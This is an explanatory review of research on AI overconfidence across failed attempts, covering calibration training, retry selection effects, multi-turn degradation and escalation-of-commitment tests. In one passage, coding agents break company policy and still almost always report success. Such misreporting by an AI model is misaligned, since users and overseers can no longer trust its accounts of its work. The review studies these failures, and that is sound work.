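Developers also train and test models on tasks with a definite right answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring of these tasks encourages bluffing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model can expect a better score if it always guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked gave no credit for admitting ignorance, including SWE-bench, where a patch either passes the tests or doesn't.

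They propose stating a confidence threshold in the test instructions. A test might say to answer only when more than 90% confident, because a wrong answer loses nine points. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − 9(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only if p is above 90%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training could cut wrong answers considerably without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

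This kind of scoring helps explain why an assistant offers a third fix when it might do better to admit that it is stuck. It explains less clearly why the assistant sounds sure of the fix, because a grader who checks only the answer gives "Paris, but I'm only 30% sure" the same mark as "Paris".

But models can come to sound more certain as a side effect of training. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of confidence, and they asked for the model's confidence only after training. Its accuracy had risen from 40% to 63%, its ECE was 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50, exactly the figures a model would produce if it said "100%" every time. Its confidence had gone up, since its accuracy and ECE before training imply an average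 confidence of no more than 93%.

Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, make a related argument about agents. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 write code to handle orders, stock and staff leave at a fictional company. In one task, company policy was to buy only from American suppliers. The agent wrote code that accepted suppliers with words such as "American" or "Northern" in their names, without checking their addresses. The code ran without errors. The agents almost always reported success, whether or not they had followed the rules.

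Ivanov and colleagues suggest that training on code teaches agents to treat a task as done once the code runs. Programming gives them plenty of clear signals, such as failed tests and error messages, but nothing in the company's software showed an error when an agent broke a policy. This explanation is plausible, but the case study doesn't test it. An agent that hadn't noticed its mistake would report success no matter how its developers had trained it.

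### Why a high level isn't a rise

All of these findings concern how confident a model is, rather than how its confidence changes between attempts. Post-training ends before the conversation starts, so the model isn't still learning from rewards as its attempts fail. If it had simply learned to sound 95% sure, it would sound 95% sure of every fix, and its confidence would be too high but wouldn't rise. A model that starts at 98% has almost no room to become surer. Post-training also isn't enough by itself to cause a rise, since the confidence of two post-trained assistants, GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, fell in the coding studies.

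Training can raise a model's confidence over repeated failed attempts only if it teaches the model to respond to something that changes between attempts. The user's mood is an obvious candidate. When two fixes have failed and the user is fed up, raters may value a reassuring reply more than they would have at the start. If so, the reward model would learn to score assurance higher after complaints, and the assistant would learn to offer more of it then.

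Researchers could test this with Leng and colleagues' method, by taking conversations with zero to three reported failures, attaching high and low confidence to the same next reply, and checking whether the reward model's preference for the high-confidence version grows with the number of failures. When Leng and colleagues corrected their reward models, they kept only single-turn prompts because they considered longer conversations unsuitable for assigning confidence scores.

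The timing of the reward may matter too. If the reward model scores each reply as soon as the assistant has written it, "this will fix the problem" gets its score before anyone has tried the fix. The failure only appears in the user's next message, too late to change that score. Scoring whole conversations would reduce the reward for promises that turn out to be false. But scoring single replies only removes a reason to become less sure, so it explains flat confidence better than rising confidence. Something like the displeased user would still be needed to explain a rise.

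Coding agents often clear one error message after another as they work, and if Ivanov and colleagues are right, this could also make them more confident. An agent that has learned to read code that runs as success could become surer with every error it removes, even if the original fault is still there. This would fit the slow rise in confidence that Barkan and colleagues saw in the Sonnet models on tasks the models went on to fail, although that experiment doesn't show what caused the rise.

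The most direct test would compare a base model with its post-trained version across the same failed attempts, but none of the studies described here did this. Both versions would read the same transcript and estimate the chance that the next fix will work. For example, the base model's estimate might fall from 60% to 50% over three failures. If the post-trained model's estimate fell from 90% to 80%, training would have raised the level of confidence but not affected the change. If it rose from 90% to 95%, training would have turned a fall into a rise. Base models often need worked examples before they answer in the right format, and examples can shift confidence, so both versions should see the same ones.

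### Rewarding calibration

Damani and colleagues also tried to train overconfidence away. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer. The reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward works out to

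p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Stating 100% confidence lowers the average reward most when a fix is least likely to work. If the booking page assistant's next fix has a 20% chance of working, the average reward is 0.04 for stating 20% and −0.60 for stating 100%. If the fix has an 80% chance, the average reward is 0.64 for stating 80% and 0.60 for stating 100%.

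The reward for a right answer is essential because, with the penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. Some other penalties create the same problem even when right answers earn a point. Under the logarithmic penalty, for example, a model that honestly gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right would earn −0.07 on average, which is less than the zero it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence.

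The table compares three versions of Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues removed some necessary paragraphs from many of the training questions, so that the model would often have reason to be unsure. The last column shows the average for six other sets of questions, which the model hadn't trained on.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
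| Rewarded for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with very little loss of accuracy. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning. Telling the second model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model reached 0.09 without it. On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's ECE of 0.21 was better than the alternatives' but still poor. The model sometimes gave several incompatible answers to the same question, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

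A model that is already very overconfident may be hard to train this way. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training uses only the confidence values the model produces. The training compares several replies to the same question and reinforces the ones that received higher rewards. If the model always states 95% or 100%, the training can't reinforce a stated confidence of 40%, even when 40% would have received a higher reward.

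RLCR's tests all involve one answer to one question. Hathidara extended the idea to agents that take many steps, with a reward that was half for choosing the right action, 30% for calibration and 20% for following the format. The calibration part was important, since training on the task alone raised the AUROC of the agent's confidence on the shopping tasks only from 0.50 to about 0.56. Some runs with a different training algorithm failed altogether because the agent settled on a single confidence value, which left it no differences to learn from.

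Zhang and colleagues found that a user's attempts at persuasion during a conversation can make calibration worse, and they proposed MTCal, a method that minimises calibration error at every turn. But persuasion isn't the same as a failed fix, and Hathidara's AUROC doesn't measure whether an agent's confidence falls from one failure to the next. Teaching a model to lower its confidence in this way would require training conversations with several reported failures, and a reward that compares the confidence stated for each new attempt with whether that attempt worked.

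## Can overconfidence grow while stated confidence stays the same?

Overconfidence is the gap between stated confidence and the success rate, so it grows when the success rate falls and stated confidence stays the same. The success rate often falls from one attempt to the next, partly because people retry only the tasks that failed, so later attempts are mostly at hard tasks. The conversation can also make a model worse at a task it could have solved in a fresh chat.

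### Retrying only what failed

Suppose an assistant has 100 bugs to fix. Half are easy, and each attempt at one has an 80% chance of working. The other half are hard, and each attempt has a 10% chance. After each round, the user asks the assistant to retry the bugs that remain. The first round fixes 40 easy bugs and 5 hard ones, so 45% of the attempts succeed. That leaves 10 easy bugs and 45 hard ones. The second round should fix 8 of the easy ones and 4.5 of the hard ones, or about 23% of the 55.

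| Attempt | Easy bugs left | Hard bugs left | Success rate | Overconfidence if the assistant always says 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 50 | 45% | 35 points |
| Second | 10 | 45 | 23% | 57 points |
| Third | 2 | 40.5 | 13% | 67 points |

The assistant hasn't become worse at fixing bugs. The example assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that a failure doesn't change the chance that the next attempt at the same bug will work. In practice, a failure might raise that chance by ruling out a cause, or lower it by leaving a bad idea in the context.

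Selection could explain some users' complaints. Conversations end once the assistant fixes the bug, so long conversations are mostly about hard bugs. In this example, "this will fix it" would be true 45% of the time in a first reply and 13% of the time in a third. A user might conclude that the assistant was becoming more confident, even if its wording never changed.

An assistant that can't tell easy bugs from hard ones should lower its confidence from 45% to 23% to 13% over two failed attempts. One that can tell them apart perfectly should give 80% for every easy bug and 10% for every hard one, and keep those estimates after each failure. Its average confidence on the unsolved bugs would fall by the same amounts, because more of the easy ones get solved. A falling average therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything from its failures.

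Pooling the attempts hides how calibration changes between rounds. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model calibrated at every turn is also calibrated over all turns together, but the reverse isn't true. Over the three rounds, 32% of attempts succeed. An assistant that always stated 32% confidence would have a pooled calibration error of zero, even though it was 13 points underconfident on first attempts and 19 points overconfident on third attempts.

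Real tasks differ in difficulty about as much as the invented bugs do. *Bank-World* (2026) gave current models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, OpenAI's Sol passed eight tasks on every attempt and five on none. A user who retried only the failures would have finished those eight tasks after one attempt and would still have been retrying those five at the end. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight of its runs. Modified versions of the agent then ran 664 more times on those 83 tasks and succeeded only 10 times (1.5%). Eight failures don't prove that a task is impossible, though. If a task has a 10% success rate, there is a 43% chance that eight independent attempts will all fail.

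The chance of success can keep falling for a long time. For a single problem with success rate p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks quickly. But *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows that the average over many problems can shrink much more slowly, roughly as n^(−α) for some constant α, if enough problems have success rates near zero. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt works is then

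1 − (n / (n + 1))^α, or about α/n when n is large.

When α is 0.5, the chance of success is about 5% after ten failures and 2.4% after twenty. Laplace's rule, which gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) after n failures, behaves like the case where α is 1.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) propose a strategy for dividing a fixed number of attempts among problems. The model tries every problem once, then retries only the ones it failed. They prove that when attempts are independent, no other way of dividing them solves more problems on average, because a problem the model has already failed is more likely to be hard than one it hasn't tried.

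### When the conversation makes the model worse

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, gave 18 models a set of short Python problems, with one initial attempt and up to five rounds of debugging. They report that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts. But in the invented example, the success rate falls by 70% between the first and third attempts with no loss of ability, so selection alone could explain a decline of that size.

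Their second experiment is more informative. They cleared the conversation partway through and let the model start again from the original problem, keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting once debugging had lost about 80% of its estimated effectiveness raised the final accuracy of all nine models they list. The average gain was 3.5 points. Llama 3.1 8B went from 73% to 82%, but some of the other models solved only one more problem. Restarting earlier helped seven of the nine. If selection were the only cause, restarting would make no difference, because the unsolved problems would be just as hard as before.

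A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split the instructions for tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems into pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction in one message. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved 95% of the original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm.

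The models' consistency fell more than their best results did. Good and bad runs with the same instruction differed by about 50 points on average. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution before they had all the requirements, then kept building on it. On the coding and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 31 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64 when it came in the last fifth.

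In one version, which resembles failure feedback, the user followed the last piece by telling the model that its earlier solutions were wrong and listing all the requirements again. This recap raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59% to 77%, but the model scored 91% when it received the same list at the start. If the failed attempts had done no harm, the recap should have led to at least 32 more solutions per 100 problems, because GPT-4o could solve 91 from the list alone and had solved only 59 before the recap. It led to about 18 more, and selection can't explain that shortfall.

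Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with five models and found losses ranging from 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna to 22 points for Qwen3-14B. They also replaced the models' earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", which recovered less than 3 points on average. The replacement raised scores by 22 points on function-calling tasks but lowered them by 13 points on coding, where an earlier draft is presumably useful. So although models make more mistakes after a history full of mistakes, their own replies account for only a small part of the average loss here. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested whether models could decline to choose any of the options offered. Presenting the options over several turns lowered GPT-4o's score by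 17 points but GPT-5.2's by only 2.

In conversations about code, a change can also break something that used to work. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models over eight rounds of changing requirements. Depending on the model, the code lost some previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks.

None of these experiments measured confidence, but if stated confidence stayed the same in such conversations, overconfidence would grow by as much as accuracy fell.

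### Challenging right and wrong answers alike

Researchers can avoid selecting for questions the model got wrong by asking again about every question. He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) did this with GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked nearly 3,000 multiple-choice mathematics questions and followed each with the same short challenge nine times, adding no new information.

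GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy fell most after "You are wrong", from 31.5% to 19.1% at its lowest point. Gemini's fell from 41.0% to 29.1%. "Are you sure?" lowered each model's accuracy by about 5 points. When He and colleagues repeated 500 questions to Gemini without any challenge, its accuracy varied by less than 3 points, so conversation length alone didn't cause the drops. They give no error bars, and both models are small or old.

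They describe the process with two probabilities. Let r be the chance that a right answer becomes wrong at the next turn, and w the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. If both stay constant, accuracy drifts towards

w / (w + r)

For example, if r is 20% and w is 10%, accuracy ends up at 33%, whether it started higher or lower. This explains an odd result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, where GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose by about 2 points from 10% because the model had few right answers to lose by switching.

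The programmer with the broken booking page, however, complained only when the page was still broken. If every complaint is true, the model has no right answers to abandon, so only w matters. The falls that He and colleagues measured therefore show how models respond to unfounded pressure, and accurate reports of failure might do less harm.

### Calibration error at each turn

Zhang and colleagues put the same kind of pressure on models while measuring their confidence. They used ECE@T, which is the usual expected calibration error computed only over the answers given at turn T.

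Three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered factual questions in a few words. After each answer, the model received one of eight messages chosen at random. Some asked whether it was certain, one called its response stupid, and another suggested a different answer. The conversation ended when the model changed its answer or after five turns. Every conversation had a second turn, so selection can't explain a change between the first turn and the second. Later turns include only conversations in which the model had kept its answer when challenged.

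The table shows the error, in percentage points, for stated confidence and for MTCal, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy. TriviaQA contains trivia, SciQ contains school science, and NQ contains questions people typed into Google.

| Model | Questions | Stated, turn 1 | Stated, turn 2 | MTCal, turn 1 | MTCal, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 22.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 | 2.3 |
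| | SciQ | 15.1 | 32.1 | 5.4 | 6.4 |
| | NQ | 41.7 | 51.1 | 5.2 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TriviaQA | 43.6 | 58.2 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| | SciQ | 20.2 | 35.5 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| | NQ | 33.9 | 45.8 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 26.4 | 30.9 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| | SciQ | 15.0 | 19.8 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| | NQ | 48.1 | 47.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The calibration of stated confidence got worse in eight of the nine cases and barely changed for Gemma in the ninth. These figures don't show whether confidence rose or accuracy fell, since either would increase the error.

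The paper reports that, when confidence was measured by sequence likelihood, Llama's error on TriviaQA rose from 6.4 to 26.4 points and its answers became overconfident. On average, 23.7% of the conversations in which Llama's likelihood rose had gone from a right answer to a wrong one. These cases are especially misleading because a user who relied on the likelihood would trust the wrong answer more than the right one.

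Zhang and colleagues also scored the same later answers without the conversation, using only the original question and the answer. This reduced Llama's error at the second turn from 26.4 points to 8.1, and the error stayed below 10 through the fifth turn. Accuracy was unchanged because the answers were the same, so falling accuracy can't fully explain the larger error. Apparently, likelihood fell along with accuracy when the conversation was left out, and including the conversation kept it too high. Qwen and Gemma showed smaller differences in the same direction. Stated confidence was not tested this way.

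### How MTCal and ConfChat work

MTCal is a hidden-state probe, a small neural network trained without changing the language model. To train it, the researchers group the answers from each turn by sequence likelihood and calculate the share of correct answers in each group. If half of the second-turn answers with a likelihood between 80% and 90% are correct, the network learns to output 50% for each of them. The researchers train the network on these shares because minimising the calibration error directly is impractical, as sorting answers into groups doesn't give the smooth error signal that training needs.

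MTCal has to treat each turn separately. In a version that pooled the turns, Llama's error on TriviaQA still rose from 6.6 to 21.3 points, while with MTCal it fell from 5.0 to 2.3. A network trained only on TriviaQA also worked nearly as well on the other two question sets.

In one example, Llama correctly named Henry IV as the first king of the House of Lancaster. MTCal's confidence rose from 65% to 69% to 75% as Llama kept this answer through two challenges, then dropped to 44% when it switched to a wrong one. The rise makes sense, because an answer that a model keeps under unfounded pressure is more likely to be right. But a fix that the model keeps proposing after a true report of failure is still wrong, so MTCal would need retraining for failed attempts. MTCal also requires access to hidden states, which the makers of closed models don't provide.

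ConfChat uses these estimates to choose the model's words. At each step it takes the five likeliest next tokens and scores each one as

0.4 × its probability + 0.6 × MTCal's confidence

From the second turn on, it also includes the candidates from the first turn, and adds the two scores for any token that appears in both sets. This raised accuracy by 1.3 points on average at the first turn and kept it fairly stable under later challenges. However, after a real failure the model needs to try something else, and the extra weight on the first answer would probably make that harder.

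### Separating the causes

An experiment on repeated attempts should report confidence and success separately for every attempt, because a change in the gap between them could come from either one. It should also measure the trend in confidence separately from calibration, since a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested models on guessing games with accumulating clues. They calculate calibration at each stage and measure the trend with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 if confidence falls at every turn to 1 if it always rises.

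To detect a true rise in confidence, researchers must compare confidence on the same tasks across attempts. Suppose that on first attempts the assistant with 100 bugs states 90% confidence on easy ones and 60% on hard ones, for an average of 75%. Nearly all the bugs that reach the third attempt are hard, and the assistant's average confidence on them was 61% at first. If its average on third attempts is still 75%, its confidence on these bugs has risen by 14 points, even though the overall average is the same on first and third attempts.

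The SWE-Bench experiment avoided this problem by keeping finished tasks in its averages, but many studies of conversations have fewer cases at later turns. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75 to 59 over the first three turns. All 238 conversations had at least three turns, so a changing sample can't explain the fall, though the follow-up questions may have been harder. Only 40 conversations reached the sixth turn.

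Harder tasks are more likely to remain unsolved after several attempts, so a lower success rate on later retries could reflect this selection rather than a real loss of ability. Telling the two apart requires fresh attempts at the tasks that kept failing. Research on how long agents can work without failing has a similar problem. Agents seem to become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that comparing different tasks can't show whether the risk falls within each task or agents just last longer on the easier ones.

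Suppose the assistant states 80% confidence in every first attempt to fix a bug and 85% in every third attempt, while its success rate falls from 45% to 5%. Its overconfidence grows by 45 points, from 35 to 80. The researchers then have it retry the bugs that reached the third round, each in a new chat, and it fixes 13% of them. Of the 45 points, 5 come from higher confidence, 32 from the selection of harder bugs (45% to 13%), and 8 from the conversation (13% to 5%). The retries must be separate from the attempts that decided which bugs reached the third round, since all of those failed by definition.

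## Is this the escalation of commitment seen in people?

The behavior matches escalation of commitment only in part. Psychologists use that term for the way people often put more money into a project they chose after it has gone badly. Language models given the same choice have mostly moved the money elsewhere, but some prompts have produced the human pattern, notably one that asked the model to play a character with a great deal to lose. A better human parallel for rising confidence is a finding that bettors at a racecourse were surer of their horse just after betting than just before.

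### Staw's investment task

Barry Staw published the classic experiment in 1976 as *Knee-deep in the big muddy*. He asked 240 business students to act as a financial executive at an invented company with falling profits. The company had $10 million of research money to give to one of its two main divisions. The students studied ten years of financial results and chose the division they thought would contribute more to future earnings.

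The story then moved ahead to 1972. Some students read that their division had recovered since the investment, and others read that it had declined further. They now had another $20 million to split between the two divisions however they liked.

Staw also varied who was responsible for the first decision. Some students made both decisions, while others made only the second, after reading that another executive had picked the division in 1967. He measured how much of the $20 million the students gave to the division that had received the first investment.

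Students who had picked a division themselves and then seen it decline gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave between $8 million and $9.5 million. Bad results and responsibility for the choice each made little difference alone, but together they added about $4 million.

Giving more to a struggling division can be reasonable, since it may need the research. But the students who inherited a declining division read the same kind of figures and gave it much less. Staw explained the difference as self-justification by the students who had chosen the division themselves, because cutting it off would have meant admitting a mistake, while more money might still prove their first choice right.

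A simpler explanation is that students who picked a division gave it more money because they thought it was the better one, whereas those who inherited a division often got one they would have rejected. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued in 2009 that such preferences lie behind the effect of responsibility. But a preference should also have raised funding after good results, and in that case the students who had made the first choice gave only about $1 million more than those who hadn't.

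### Why people persist

Besides self-justification by the person who made the decision, another explanation is sunk cost, the money already spent. Nothing can recover that money, so it shouldn't affect what to do next, but people hate to waste it. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane when a competitor brought out a better one. Of 48 people, 41 said they would spend the last million. When nothing had yet been spent on the plane, only 10 of 60 said they would spend a million on it.

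In that story the plane was also 90% finished, which might matter more than the $9 million. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland varied the two separately in 1993 and found that people cared much more about how close a project was to completion than about how much it had cost. This can be sensible, because a project that needs only one more million is worth finishing if the result is worth more than a million, even if starting it was a mistake.

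Glen Whyte proposed in 1986 that escalation comes from how people feel about losses. Suppose a company has spent $10 million, and another $5 million would give it a 20% chance of earning back the whole $15 million. Continuing costs $5 million and returns only $3 million on average. But stopping makes the $10 million loss certain, and people tend to feel the first millions of a loss more keenly than later ones. If the pain of a loss grew with its square root, the pain of stopping would be √10, or 3.16, and the average pain of continuing would be 0.8 × √15, or 3.10, so the company would continue.

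Experiments on framing support the idea that people gamble to avoid a certain loss. In a well-known example by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people choose between two programmes for fighting a disease. Most choose the safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but most choose the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths. This tendency could explain why people persist with projects that somebody else started, which self-justification doesn't explain.

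Joel Brockner concluded in a 1992 review that self-justification only partly explains escalation of commitment. Dustin Sleesman and colleagues came to a similar view in a 2012 meta-analysis of decades of experiments. They grouped the causes into features of the project, the decision-maker's psychology, social pressures and the structure of the organisation, and responsibility for the first decision was one of many contributors.

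### Spending more and believing more

Staw measured how much money people allocated, not how likely they thought the division was to succeed. In the square-root example, the company continues even though it knows its chance is only 20%. A manager can keep funding a project she expects to fail, and a person can grow surer of a decision without spending more on it.

Robert Knox and James Inkster measured confidence directly in 1968, at a racecourse in Vancouver. They asked people making $2 bets to rate their horse's chance of winning on a seven-point scale. The median rating was 3.48 among 69 people about to bet and 4.81 among 72 who had just done so, although nothing about the horses had changed. Knox and Inkster suggested that people feel uncomfortable about a decision they can't undo, and relieve the discomfort by believing in it more firmly. A second study at a harness-racing track had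 a similar result.

The races hadn't been run yet, so these bettors were like a model that hasn't been told whether its answer is right. In the closest result for a model, Google's Gemma was more confident in its first answer when it could see that answer. The racecourse studies didn't test how the bettors would rate their own judgement after three losses. In an easier setting, people in all three tasks run by Cash and colleagues lowered their estimates of their own scores after playing.

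Arkes and Blumer found that people who had already put money into a project rated its chance of success higher than people who hadn't. Self-justification would explain this well, since the easiest way to defend an investment is to believe it will pay off. But people might also keep investing to avoid a sure loss, which doesn't require that belief. So even if models escalate as people do, their confidence might not rise, depending on why they escalate.

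### Staw's task with a language model

In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran a version of Staw's experiment 2,000 times on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The amounts are the averages given to the division funded first, in millions of dollars.

| Who made the first choice | What the division did next | Staw's students | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker | Declined | about 13 | 4.7 |
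| The decision-maker | Recovered | about 9 | 14.4 |
| A predecessor | Declined | about 9 | 5.2 |
| A predecessor | Recovered | about 8 | 14.2 |

The model put about 70% of the money into a division that had recovered and about a quarter into one that had declined. When the first choice had been its own, o4-mini gave a declining division half a million less, a small effect in the opposite direction from the one in people. That difference may not be due to responsibility, because only the prompts in which the model had made the first choice also warned it that its job depended on sound judgement.

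Barkett and colleagues kept the original divisions and dates from Staw's famous experiment, so o4-mini could have recognised it and identified which answer counts as a mistake. Their results would be more convincing with a new company and a less recognisable choice.

In a second study, also of 2,000 trials, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. It never supported putting more money into a division that had declined, but it supported moving money out of such a division only 12.6% of the time. When the division had recovered, it supported moving money out 85.8% of the time. An adviser who judged plans by performance would have supported moving money out more often after a decline than after a recovery, so it is hard to say what these answers measure.

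Escalation did appear in the third study, in which two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages before deciding what to do about a failing investment. Barkett and colleagues counted escalation in 46.2% of 249 trials when one copy was the vice-president and the other an assistant, and in 99.2% of 251 trials when the two were equals. A difference this large would matter for teams of agents, but at least some of the reported figures must be wrong. The paper gives the average share of money going to Consumer Products as 0.462 in one condition and 0.992 in the other, the same figures as the escalation rates. It then gives the average over both conditions as 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size would average about 0.73.

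The last study produced the strongest apparent escalation from a single copy of the model. Across 2,000 trials, o4-mini played a vice-president who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while a rival division was gaining. The character's stock options depended on the failing division, his reputation and job were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. When asked to divide $50 million, the model gave the failing division 69% on average, or about $34 million, and at least 60% in 97% of trials.

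Barkett and colleagues compared this with an even split, which isn't a proper control. They didn't run the same story without the personal pressures, so the effect of those pressures is unknown. The prompt asked the model to decide as a leader dealing with sunk costs and his own legacy, and gave him a financial reason to favour the division. A novelist writing this man's decision might well have him do the same. The study shows that o4-mini can produce escalation when a prompt describes someone likely to escalate, but not that it becomes attached to its own decisions.

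### Other tests of sunk cost and responsibility

A simpler test is to describe a failing project with and without a sentence about the money already spent. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) used twelve versions of this test on gpt-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, which chose whether to continue each project. Some versions named the psychological effect being tested, some used invented scenarios instead of textbook ones, and some told the model to be agreeable or sceptical.

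Mentioning the earlier investment did not change the share of decisions to continue in nine versions, and changed it by less than two percentage points in the other three. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points. Naming the experiment in the prompt also made no difference. In a test of conformity, however, naming the famous conformity experiment raised the rate at which the same model followed a group's obviously wrong answer from zero to 83%.

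The prompts may have made the sunk-cost task too easy, though. They stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would be more cost-effective, so a model that followed the hint had little chance to show a bias. Failing projects rarely come with such clear statements, and an effect might appear when the case for stopping is less obvious. However, Bose cites a 2026 test of eight models by Antonio Pagliaro, who also found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects.

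An older evaluation, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested responsibility instead of money. It gave 20 models 1,000 pairs of management problems on escalation. Each problem described a past decision and evidence that it had been wrong, and the model had to say how strongly it intended to change the decision. In each pair, one version attributed the decision to the model and the other to somebody else.

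The score for each pair ran from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant the model was more reluctant to change its own decision than someone else's. GPT-4o averaged 0.12, about what a model would score if it were 70% inclined to change its own decision and 80% inclined to change someone else's. Its scores for anchoring (being swayed by an irrelevant number) and framing were much higher, at 0.60 and 0.48. GPT-4o hadn't made any of the decisions attributed to it, so even the small effect reflects how it responded to being told that it had.

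Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, list sunk cost and escalation as one of eleven kinds of bias, but they measure it only as part of a broader group of judgement biases. For that group they reused the 2024 problems, which include the escalation test but none specifically about sunk cost. They also tested two possible remedies on the group. Telling models to consider only the objective facts lowered accuracy on the judgement problems by 4.4 points. Steering models' activations away from judgement biases reduced those biases, but steering in random directions reduced them about as much. Neither result shows the effect on escalation alone.

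People also persist with goals in games where they could earn more by switching. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) adapts one of these games for language models. Players choose crabs, octopuses or fish, then try to fill a net with that animal as offers come in. The paper concludes that models rarely choose goals as people do unless researchers use special techniques. It adds that this mismatch may be a good thing, since people can lose rewards by persisting.

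### Agents that follow a dead end

These tests use a one- or two-paragraph description of an investment. An agent that has spent an hour on the wrong approach has a long record of its own work in its context, which might make it more likely to persist with that approach. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this with recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

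The agents searched small collections of invented documents to answer questions such as which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials had founded. The answer lay along a trail of four documents, starting with the delegation that the curator came from. Another trail began with the organising committee and did not lead to the answer. Xiao and Yu placed up to ten steps along this useless trail in the agent's history, as if it had already taken them, and asked it to continue. The agent then had twelve more actions to search or read. They counted it as having changed strategy if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the useful trail.

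For comparison, the researchers gave the same agents an equally long history of searches for unrelated documents. Eight of the nine models changed strategy less often after the dead end than after the unrelated searches, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference. The difference was small for seven of the eight, between 4 and 17 percentage points, but Alibaba's Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 87% of trials after the unrelated searches and in only 23.5% after the dead end. The length of the history alone affected only Qwen3-Next, which changed strategy in every trial when it had no history.

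This looks like escalation, but it could be something simpler. Nobody told the agents that the trail was a dead end, and the final message asked them to continue where they had left off. That instruction has an obvious meaning after ten searches on one trail, but not after ten unrelated searches. The agents may also have imitated the searches in their history, as models do with other features of their earlier replies.

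Xiao and Yu also tested whether it mattered who had done the earlier work. They summarised the same steps at the start of the question, either as work the agent had done so far or as notes from a previous assistant. None of the ten models showed a detectable difference in how often it changed strategy. The largest estimated difference was 8 points for Qwen3-Next, which changed strategy less often when the work was somebody else's, the opposite of what self-justification would predict.

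This counts against self-justification, though not decisively. Both summaries appeared in the user's message, so the experiment tested the effect of the label but not the effect of seeing the work in the agent's own turns. The latter mattered more when Khullar and colleagues had models rate code. In a separate version of the search experiment, rigged results led the agents to follow the wrong trail themselves. Many finished before they reached a search with normal results, but most of those that reached one changed strategy. The agents also stated their confidence when they gave their final answers, but the main results concern what they searched for and what they answered.

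### How far the comparison holds

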